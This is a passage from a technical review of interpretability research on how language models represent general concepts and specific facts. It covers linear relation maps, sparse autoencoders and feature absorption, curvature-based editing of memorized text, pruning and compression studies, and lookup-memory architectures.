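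The maps can also recover a fact from the activations when the model doesn't state it. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence again. It gave the true answer only 2% of the time. The map for the relation, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and in the top three in 71%.

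A map for "capital of" may give the right answers even if its matrix contains nothing specific to capitals. The matrix could raise the scores of everything associated with France, while $b_r$ raises the scores of capital cities in general. "Paris" would then get the highest score, as in the example from *Summing Up the Facts*, so agreement with the model's answers can't rule this out. A researcher could test it by combining the matrix for capitals with the $b_r$ for languages. If the result were "French", the matrix would contain little more than information about which country is involved.

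### Hierarchies in the middle layers

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) used such maps to look for hierarchies in the middle layers, which Park and colleagues' method can't reach. They made one map for each step in a hierarchy, such as from a country to its region, and ran it backwards from the parent to get a direction for its children. They then matched each name to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the name's activation.

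They held out whole branches of each hierarchy. For places, they built the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The maps identified the right parent from Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 68% of places, 89% of people and 93% of organizations, but only 52% of research topics. Averaging the activations of each parent's children was less accurate in every domain, at 29–47%. They used only relations that the model had already answered correctly in multiple choice, so these figures measure how readable the model's knowledge is rather than how much it knows.

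The method sometimes identified a broad category correctly but got the narrower one wrong, or the reverse. For the Chinese city of Leping, it correctly chose Eastern Asia as the region but wrongly chose India as the country. It correctly classified dolphins as cetaceans but chose "fish" as the broader group.

Sakata and colleagues also edited the models' activations, for example by subtracting the direction for "part of France" at "Paris" and adding the one for "part of Germany". They counted an edit as successful if Germany became more probable than France. On examples that all four models answered correctly, the results for organisms show how much a direction's accuracy for reading a concept can differ from its influence on the model's output.

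| Model | Correct parent identified | Intervention succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 90% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 81% | 35% |
| Qwen3 14B | 80% | 12% |

The first column alone suggests that Qwen3 14B represents these categories about as well as the other models do. Its result in the second column could mean that it relies less on these directions, or that the intervention is poorly suited to it.

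Information about hierarchy occupied about 150 to 250 of the 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in the models' activations. Different domains tended to use different dimensions, so the directions that place a city in a country mostly differ from those that place a golfer among athletes. However, the hierarchies were arranged very similarly within their separate sets of dimensions. The models therefore seem to repeat a common pattern in each domain instead of using one set of directions for every case of "belongs to".

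## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each of a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It needs no labeled examples, whereas a linear probe can find a concept only if researchers have already chosen it and collected examples of it. Researchers work out what each direction stands for afterwards. They also choose the size of the dictionary, which partly determines whether the model's features look general or specific.

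### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the reason for giving the dictionary more directions than the activations have dimensions. Suppose a model has only two dimensions for three features, "France", "chemistry" and "baseball". It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad c = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

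In a text about France alone, the activation is $a$. Its dot product is 1 with $a$ and −1/2 with each of the other two directions. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so only "France" registers. In a text about French chemistry, the activation is $a + b$, and "France" and "chemistry" each register at half strength. If a text involves all three subjects, the directions cancel out and the activation is $(0,0)$. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

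Real models have room for far more features because a space with thousands of dimensions contains a huge number of nearly orthogonal directions. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Beckmann points out that weights can still store associations under superposition. A weight matrix can turn the direction for Michael Jordan into the direction for basketball, even if neither direction lines up with a single neuron.

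### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry in the list is a latent, and each latent has its own direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The dictionary size is the number of latents. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is part of the autoencoder and may not match any feature that the model uses.

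Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimize the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of the active latents. The researcher sets the penalty's weight $\lambda$. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents.

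The two-dimensional example shows how this objective can produce misleading latents. With three latents along $a$, $b$ and $c$, the autoencoder must activate two latents at strength 1 to rebuild the activation for French chemistry exactly, which gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A fourth latent along $a + b$, which also has length 1, can rebuild the activation by itself for a penalty of $\lambda$. The larger dictionary therefore gains a latent for "French chemistry", although the model has only the two separate features. Researchers call this feature composition.

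### Broad features that split

More often, researchers notice feature splitting, where one broad latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A larger dictionary had three latents in its place, one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

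Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting with a task that has clear answers, recognizing the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B and a published set of autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. One autoencoder had two latents for words starting with the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To detect splits, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever one more latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the classifier finds most of the right words and few wrong ones. In clear cases such as L, the rise was between 0.05 and 0.1.

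A pair of latents for "l" and "L" is as easy to understand as one latent for both, so splitting isn't necessarily a fault, and either version might suit a particular study. But the model and its activations are the same in both cases, so if one team reports a general feature and another reports several specific ones, the first thing to compare is the size of their dictionaries.

### Which concepts get their own latent

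Templeton and colleagues gave the best-known account of how dictionary size interacts with concept frequency. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model of March 2024. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
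|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared how often concepts such as chemical elements and cities occurred in the training text with whether each had its own latent. A concept had about an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was close to one divided by the number of live latents. That frequency was roughly one occurrence per million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one per 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

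The largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list them all. A missing latent is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. The autoencoder may represent a rare borough as a combination of broader latents, or leave it in the reconstruction error, which accounted for up to 35% of the variance in these experiments. Some "dead" latents may also stand for concepts too rare to appear in 10 million tokens.

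This rule depends on how often a concept appears, not how general it is, so "Paris" would get its own latent before the rarer category "scarab". A researcher who finds a latent for Paris and none for Ngerulmud has therefore learned little about how the model represents specific facts. A latent for either city would not contain the fact that the city is a capital, because a latent stands for a property of the input, and a fact links one property to another.

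The names that researchers give to latents can also exaggerate how specific the latents are. For one latent in the largest dictionary, nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also responded more weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that strong activations have the most influence on what the model does. That justifies the name as a description of the latent's main effect, but it doesn't justify counting the latent as a detector for one landmark. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure the opposite error, where a latent doesn't activate on text that fits its name.

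### General features with holes in them

Chanin and colleagues found that a latent can systematically fail to activate on some of the inputs it seems to detect. One latent at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It responded to most of these words but not to "short", although the model could spell "short" and a linear probe correctly identified its first letter. Instead, a latent that responded only to variants of "short" was active.

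The latent for "short" had taken over from the general latent in representing the letter S. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it was about five times as active. Switching it off harmed the model's spelling of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They call this takeover feature absorption.

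The sparsity penalty explains why absorption happens. Suppose a model represents Paris as the sum of two orthogonal vectors of length 1, one for "city" and one for whatever distinguishes Paris from other cities. An autoencoder could use one latent for each vector, with a penalty of $2\lambda$, or a single latent for their sum, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty as long as the "city" latent doesn't activate on Paris.

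Choosing the right dictionary size doesn't prevent this. Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features and trained an autoencoder with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they made one feature occur only alongside a more common one, as "Paris" does with "city", the latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer feature was present.

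Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. The count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general latents are all inactive and a single other latent has most of the effect on the model's output. It also stops at layer 17, because beyond that layer the model has already moved the first-letter information to a later token.

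For someone studying general knowledge, absorption is a more serious problem than splitting. A split concept visibly appears as several latents, but a "city" latent that fails to activate on Paris can still look intact in a list of its strongest examples. If a researcher switched that latent off and the model still treated Paris as a city, the researcher would naturally conclude that the model doesn't use the general concept for Paris, when the autoencoder may just have put the concept into another latent.

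### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training objective so that general latents have to keep working. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Each one has to rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it, so training minimizes the sum of the errors:

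$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. (A small extra term, which I leave out of the formula, keeps latents from dying.) If "city" is among the first 2,048 latents and "Paris" is not, the smallest dictionary can do well on Paris only if its "city" latent responds.

The difference appears in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent for female words, which responded to "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In one with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer responded to "Lily", because "Lily" had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but it also had a latent for female names that responded to both.

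The researchers used Gemma-2-2B to compare their design with BatchTopK, a standard design that fixes the average number of active latents. The results below are for an average of 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

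Training with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. The Matryoshka design also did better when the researchers switched off the latents for one class of text and checked whether classifiers for other classes were unaffected. Its scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs' scores often fell.

This is good evidence that much absorption comes from the training objective and not from the language model. But a latent's place in the nested order doesn't necessarily measure how general a concept is. The first latents have to reduce the error as much as possible on typical text, so a latent for a frequently mentioned individual could come before one for a rare category. The researcher also chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries.

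Later work treats the problem as reduced but not solved. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls the design a strong candidate for work with large dictionaries, but says it "does not fully resolve" the faults of sparse autoencoders. *Tree SAE* (2026), which aims to learn hierarchies of features directly, still measures absorption and splitting with the first-letter task. This task is convenient because the right answer is always clear, but spelling is an unusual kind of general knowledge, and a low absorption rate for letters doesn't guarantee one for "city" or "mammal".

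### Whether there is a correct set of features

Researchers first hoped that a large enough sparse autoencoder dictionary would contain the model's true features. Anthropic's researchers were already cautious about this in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where they publish their results. They had found interpretable features but no clear evidence that these were the "true features" or a complete set.

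Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They mainly used autoencoders of different sizes trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

One test of completeness is to add latents from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. A better reconstruction means the added latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, while a worse one means the smaller autoencoder already represented that information, which is now counted twice. Latents that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller autoencoder tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in another with 768 latents, including one that responded to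 the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder was therefore missing some features, not just representing the same features more broadly.

One test of whether latents can be divided used a meta-autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the directions of another autoencoder's latents instead of on a model's activations. It had 2,304 latents to represent a dictionary of 49,152, and about four were active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that responded to science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

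The Einstein example suggests that a direction for one individual can consist largely of general concepts, much as the embeddings in Ravfogel and colleagues' small networks were sums of attributes. But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include whatever separates Einstein from other famous German scientists. The parts it finds also depend on its own sparsity constraint and dictionary size, so there is no better reason to treat them as the true units than to treat the original latents that way.

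Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They studied two small models, and their dictionaries were smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Still, their results are strong enough to rule out the common kind of claim that treats the number of general or specific latents in an autoencoder as the number of general or specific features in the model.

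### Features involved in recalling facts

Researchers can learn more about facts from latents by changing them and watching what the model does. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for latents that distinguish names a model knows from names it doesn't. The researchers asked Gemma 2 models about players, films, songs and cities, and sorted the names by whether the model could give correct information about them. Some latents responded to known names of all four types, and others to unknown names.

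Strengthening an "unknown" latent made the chat version of the model decline questions about entities it knew, and strengthening a "known" one made it invent details about entities it didn't know. So a model can have a general feature that represents whether it has specific knowledge. Like the context state in Jang and colleagues' experiment, this feature contains no fact about any entity, but it can determine whether the model states one.

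In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model uses two facts to produce one answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", which requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. To trace how features in one layer influence those in later layers, the researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, one that reproduces the outputs of MLP layers.

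Features for Texas were active between those for Dallas and those that favor "Austin", although the prompt never mentions Texas. Other features represented the request for a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would be expected if the model first identifies the state and then looks up its capital.

The analysis also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model seems to derive the answer and, to some extent, to associate the two cities directly. However, the method replaces part of the model with an approximation, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

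### Counts of narrow and broad latents by layer

In May 2026, Chlapanis and colleagues counted latents layer by layer in Gemma-3-4B. They used 426 nouns from four categories: sensory and motor words, social words, words for internal states, and other abstract words. For each noun, another model wrote ten sentences that were phrased like easy riddles and ended in the noun. The researchers removed the noun from each sentence and recorded which latents were active at the last remaining token, where Gemma would have to predict the missing noun.

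A latent counted for a noun if its median activation over the ten sentences was above zero, so it had to be active on at least half of them. Few latents met this condition in the early layers, but about 1,500 did at layer 17 and about 3,500 at layer 24, after which the number stayed level. A latent became a candidate for a whole category if it met the condition for at least five nouns in that category. The number of candidates rose slightly after layer 15, then hardly changed until it rose suddenly in the last layer.

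Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that the model starts settling on a particular word from about layer 17, while the category candidates follow the theme of the sentence. The counts fit this account but don't establish it. The larger count includes every latent that responded to at least one noun, including the category candidates, and the researchers acknowledge that some latents may have responded by chance. A latent that responded to nearly every noun would also be a candidate for all four categories, though it would represent none of them.

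The sentences may have helped produce the category candidates. The model that wrote them was told to keep to a theme such as "visual perception" for most of the nouns, so a latent could respond to the shared theme without representing the category of the missing word. The measurements also cover only the moment before a word appears, so they can't show at which layer the model recognizes a noun it has just read.

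Some of the apparently broad latents were narrower than their labels. The researchers selected latents that correlated with people's ratings of words on dimensions such as emotion and sound, and for most dimensions the best match had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8. Strengthening the best match for the social dimension made the model list 14.7% more social properties when describing abstract words. But in the examples the researchers could inspect on a public website, the "sensory" latent responded mainly to food, and the "social" latent mainly to family relationships.

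## Separating widely shared from rarely used weights

Researchers can measure how many inputs depend on each part of a model's weights, as Merullo and colleagues did using loss curvature. Counting narrow latents does not measure how much of a model serves narrow purposes.

### Curvature for one text and for many

The loss is the model's prediction error, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. If the weights of a well-trained model move a small distance $t$ in some direction, the loss rises by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\kappa t^2$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. When $\kappa$ is large, even a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot.

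Merullo and colleagues suppressed memorized text by removing the weight directions along which the loss curves least. This may seem surprising, because earlier research had found that the loss on a memorized item is sharply curved. A small change to the weights is enough to disrupt an exact memory, so one might expect memorized text to depend on the most curved directions.

The two findings are compatible because the earlier one concerns single items and the later one an average over many texts. Suppose that 1,000 texts all depend on one direction with a curvature of 1, and that one memorized text also depends on a direction of its own with a curvature of 100. For the memorized text, its own direction is by far the sharper. Averaged over all 1,000 texts, the shared direction still has a curvature of 1, but the private one has only 0.1. (The paper describes the private directions as largely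 canceling out. But the curvature it estimates is never negative, so "diluted" is more accurate.)

### Estimating curvature from activations and gradients

The complete table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to compute for a model with billions of weights. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which describes each weight matrix $W$ with two much smaller matrices. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each token they recorded the activation $a$ entering $W$ and the gradient $g$ at its output, which measures how much a small change in each output would change the loss. They then averaged:

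$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}], \qquad F_W \approx G \otimes A.$$

Here $F_W$ is the estimated curvature for $W$, and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation treats activations and gradients as independent, which is only roughly true.

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are directions in the layer's input, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly typical inputs use that direction. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are directions in the output, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how much that direction affects the loss. Each pair of $u_i$ and $v_j$ forms a component $u_i v_j^{\top}$, which reads one input direction and writes to one output direction. Its estimated curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$.

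A component therefore has high curvature if many inputs use it and its output matters for the predictions. A component with low curvature may be important for a few inputs, or it may be active all the time and hardly affect the predictions.

To edit the model, the researchers write $W$ as a weighted sum of these components, rank them by curvature, and keep the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature. They set the rest to zero. Suppose the gradient eigenvalues are 10 and 1 and the activation eigenvalues are 5 and 1.

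| Gradient eigenvalue | Activation eigenvalue | Product | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 76% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 98% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The total is 66. Keeping 60% of it takes only the first component, and keeping 90% takes the first two. The rule doesn't depend on how large each component is in $W$ itself, so it can remove a component that makes up much of the matrix.

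### Removing the flat components

Merullo and colleagues mainly tested OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. They collected passages it had memorized, meaning that when given 64 tokens from the training text, it produced exactly the next 48. At layer 22, these passages activated the least curved half of the input directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the most curved tenth 26% more strongly.

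They then edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 (of 32), keeping 60% of the curvature. On passages they hadn't used to choose these settings, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The edit also did some general damage. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which is about the difference between choosing among 19 equally likely tokens and choosing among 23.

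The drop in recitation isn't strong evidence that curvature in particular matters. A simpler edit that ignored curvature and kept the strongest components of a matrix's singular value decomposition (SVD) reduced recitation to 3.0%, with a perplexity of 22.49. On famous historical quotations, 16.1% of exact recitations remained after the curvature edit and 17.5% after the SVD edit. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B version of the model, where 27.7% remained, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

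A test on image classifiers is more convincing because the researchers knew exactly what the model had to memorize. They gave 10% of the training images random labels. After they removed flat components, the model repeated the random label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and gave the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. With the SVD edit, the model correctly labeled only 58.9% of the mislabeled images and 67.8% of new ones.

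### From recitation to reasoning

The edited language model lost very different amounts of accuracy on different tasks.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Open-book questions, with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions about facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The most informative comparison tests the model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with and without a source. Editing the model reduced its accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% without a source, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edited model could still understand the questions and write out answers, so the edit mainly damaged its ability to recall facts from its weights.

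The edited model did worse at mathematics mostly because it made calculation mistakes. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Its accuracy on true-or-false logic expressions rose from 76.4% to 81.2%. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized sums or whether exact calculation needs its own rarely used weights.

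Merullo and colleagues tested 26 relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, and the change in accuracy varied greatly among them. Accuracy on a country's largest city or a band's lead singer changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' CEOs fell by 78% of its original value. The researchers interpret this as accuracy falling more on rare facts than on common ones.

But they ranked the relations by how readily an earlier OLMo model, trained on different text, had developed linear structure for each one, not by a direct count. That ranking tends to follow frequency. Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps also failed for company CEOs, a relation with many possible answers. The drop could be explained by how readily a relation develops linear structure, or by how many possible answers it has, instead of by rarity.

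A country's largest city is as specific a fact as a company's CEO. So if common facts do survive better, how many inputs use the weights matters more than whether the knowledge is about an individual entity.

The results also don't establish that the flat components store facts. In the three-stage account of recall, the model extracts the answer in its late layers, which include the edited layers 23–25, so the edit may have damaged extraction instead. The researchers chose these layers because editing them suppressed recitation while preserving general performance, not because facts were stored there. They studied language models from only one family, and they acknowledge that a rarely used direction could contain precise, sophisticated structure instead of a memory.

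### What pruning removes first

Pruning also removes parts of the weights. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023), Jin, Clement and colleagues used it to compare fact recall with in-context learning, the ability to use information or examples in the prompt. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models with 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by 5% of its original value.

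| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia and web questions, closed-book | 30–40% |
| Questions with a source in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Questions with a false answer in the prompt, which the model should repeat | 70% |
| Learning a simple classifier from 32 examples in the prompt | 60–70% |

The false answers rule out the possibility that the model ignored the source and used its memory. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models trained from scratch. Going from OPT-30B to OPT-13B lowered performance on closed-book questions by more than 5%, but even OPT-6.7B was large enough for the open-book ones. They conjectured that the number of parameters needed to store facts grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while a small shared set of parameters can handle many kinds of in-context learning.

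The comparison between closed and open questions is fair, because the model has to write out an answer in both. The comparison with classifiers is less fair, because guessing scores 50% on a task with two options. If accuracy on such a task falls from 80% to 76%, the model has lost 5% of its original accuracy but 13% of its accuracy above chance. The threshold therefore makes a task with few options look more robust than it is.

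### A shared order of failure

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, corrected for guessing and varied the answer format separately from the task. They preregistered their main predictions, meaning that they recorded each one, and the threshold for passing it, before running the test. They damaged eight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways. Four were random: adding noise, setting weights to zero, switching off neurons and removing layers. The others were two pruning methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, and a quantization method, GPTQ. They described the share of ability left on task $m$, after damage $d$, as

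$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)}.$$

Here $h(d)$ is the strength of the damage, which is the same for all tasks, and $n_m$ is the fragility of the task. At a strength of 0.5, a task with a fragility of 0.5 keeps 78% of its score and one with a fragility of 2 keeps 37%. More damage lowers both percentages but never reverses their order.

The order of tasks by fragility was largely the same whatever the damage. Within a model, the median correlation between tasks' fragilities was 0.90 across two kinds of random damage and 0.875 between compression and random damage. Two preregistered predictions about this order failed. Under GPTQ, the order was not consistent from one model to another, with a correlation of 0.095, and longer tasks, such as writing code or reasoning step by step, often ranked differently under added noise than under pruning.

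The answer format mattered as much as the task. Writing an answer was about 1.5 times as fragile as choosing it from a list, and writing it twice with a comma in between was about eight times as fragile. A study that tests facts with written answers and reasoning with multiple choice can therefore find that facts are more fragile only because of the format. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which tasks fail first, and nine shrank, disappeared or reversed when they corrected for chance or compared tasks within one format.

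Their evidence on frequency is also better than the relation ranking in the curvature study. They counted how often each country and its capital appeared together in Dolma, an open collection of training text, using only facts that the undamaged models knew. Rarer pairs failed earlier in all eight models. The median correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for these pairs, 0.38 for written answers to science questions, and 0.08 for codes that the model only had to find in the prompt. The low correlation for codes is what one would expect if frequency matters for recall in particular.

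How often the capital was mentioned predicted survival even among countries mentioned equally often, but how often the country was mentioned didn't predict survival among capitals mentioned equally often. Wang and Bagci use this to explain why Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found the opposite, that compression spared knowledge about obscure entities. That study grouped questions by the fame of the entity in the question instead of the answer, and didn't limit the comparison to facts the models knew before compression. Dolma is only a stand-in for the models' training data, most of which is undisclosed.

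### Whether curvature editing and pruning agree

Pruning and the curvature edit both damage recall from the weights more than the use of information in the prompt, and both seem to damage rare facts more than common ones. Neither supports a general rule that facts fail before reasoning. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, the capitals of well-known countries were among the last things the models lost, but exam questions about history and geography failed earlier than the average task. Addition became more fragile with each additional number. Both methods also damaged step-by-step mathematics, but the logic tasks that survived the curvature edit have no close equivalent in the pruning experiments.

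The order in which a model loses facts is, alone, weak evidence of where those facts are stored. Even if removing flat components hurts rare facts most, that doesn't show that those components hold the rare facts, because random noise also destroys rare facts first and doesn't target any particular weights. The facts that survived random damage were largely the ones that survived compression, with median correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 depending on the method.

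Why some facts are more fragile remains unclear. The best predictor Wang and Bagci found for differences in fragility between tasks was the model's margin, which is how much more probability it assigns to the right answer than to the most probable wrong one. Margins explained a median of 63% of these differences, but they barely predicted which individual facts survived compression.

Two results in the curvature study don't depend on the order of loss. First, tasks on which performance fell more had activated the flat directions more strongly before the edit. Second, a rival method, which learned from examples which weights to switch off, raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.59, but left accuracy at 76.6% on closed-book trivia and 61.0% on mathematical word problems, compared with 64.8% and 44.7% after the curvature edit. The curvature edit's effect on facts therefore isn't just a result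 of making the model worse overall. However, the rival method's training had rewarded it for preserving ordinary text. A better control would be to remove random components from the same three layers until perplexity rose by the same amount.

### Models with a separate memory

Researchers can build a division between shared and narrow weights into a model and see what ends up on each side after training, rather than look for one in a finished model. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) added a memory called Engram to mixture-of-experts models from DeepSeek. These models split each MLP layer into many smaller networks (experts) and use only a few of them for each token.

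Engram uses the last two or three tokens of the text to look up stored vectors in a very large table. The lookup depends only on those tokens, so "Princess of Wales" retrieves the same vectors in every text. The model then compares them with its current activation $h$ and calculates a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{h}\cdot\bar{k}}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $k$ is computed from the retrieved vectors using a learned matrix, the bars mean that both vectors are rescaled to a standard size, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in each. The model multiplies the memory's contribution by $\alpha$ and, after light processing, adds it to the residual stream. The gate can block the memory if it doesn't fit the context.

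The researchers moved parameters from the experts to the table while keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed. The best models had about 20–25% of their inactive parameters in the table. In models with about 10 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Moving many more parameters to the table made the models worse, so a lookup table could replace only part of the computation.

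They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same text, one with 5.7 billion of those parameters in the table. Fact recall improved the least with the table, though it should have improved the most if the table mainly gave the model more room for facts.

| Benchmark | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about entities) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
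| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

Cheng and colleagues' explanation is that the model can look up in the table much of what its early layers would otherwise have to work out. In an example they cite, a model without a table needs about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" is a particular person and not a country or a title. At the ends of names, the activations at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the ordinary one. In a smaller 12-layer model, a single table worked best at layer 2. The explanation also fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that models take several early layers to process a name.

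Engram therefore separates familiar phrases from the rest of the computation more than it separates facts from reasoning. It looks up table entries by a short string of tokens, not by a subject and a relation. The lookup can help the model recognize Diana, but the other layers still have to determine which relation the question is about.

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) comes closer to separating common knowledge from rare. It combines a small model of 160 million parameters with a bank of about 4.6 billion, from which the model fetches about 18 million to suit the context. Adding the bank while keeping the small model's weights frozen raised the average score on tasks that need specific knowledge by 5.1 points. When the two were trained together, preliminary results suggested that rare knowledge moved into the bank and that the small model became better at tasks requiring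 common knowledge. Training therefore seems able to use such a division when the architecture provides one. An ordinary transformer has no such bank, so it has to store rare facts in the same matrices as everything else.

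## Following concepts and facts through training

Researchers use pruning and curvature to study finished models, which already contain both general and specific knowledge. They compare checkpoints from different points in training to find out whether a model learns that capitals are cities before it learns that the capital of France is Paris, and whether it needs the concept to store the fact.

### Choosing the checkpoints and the test

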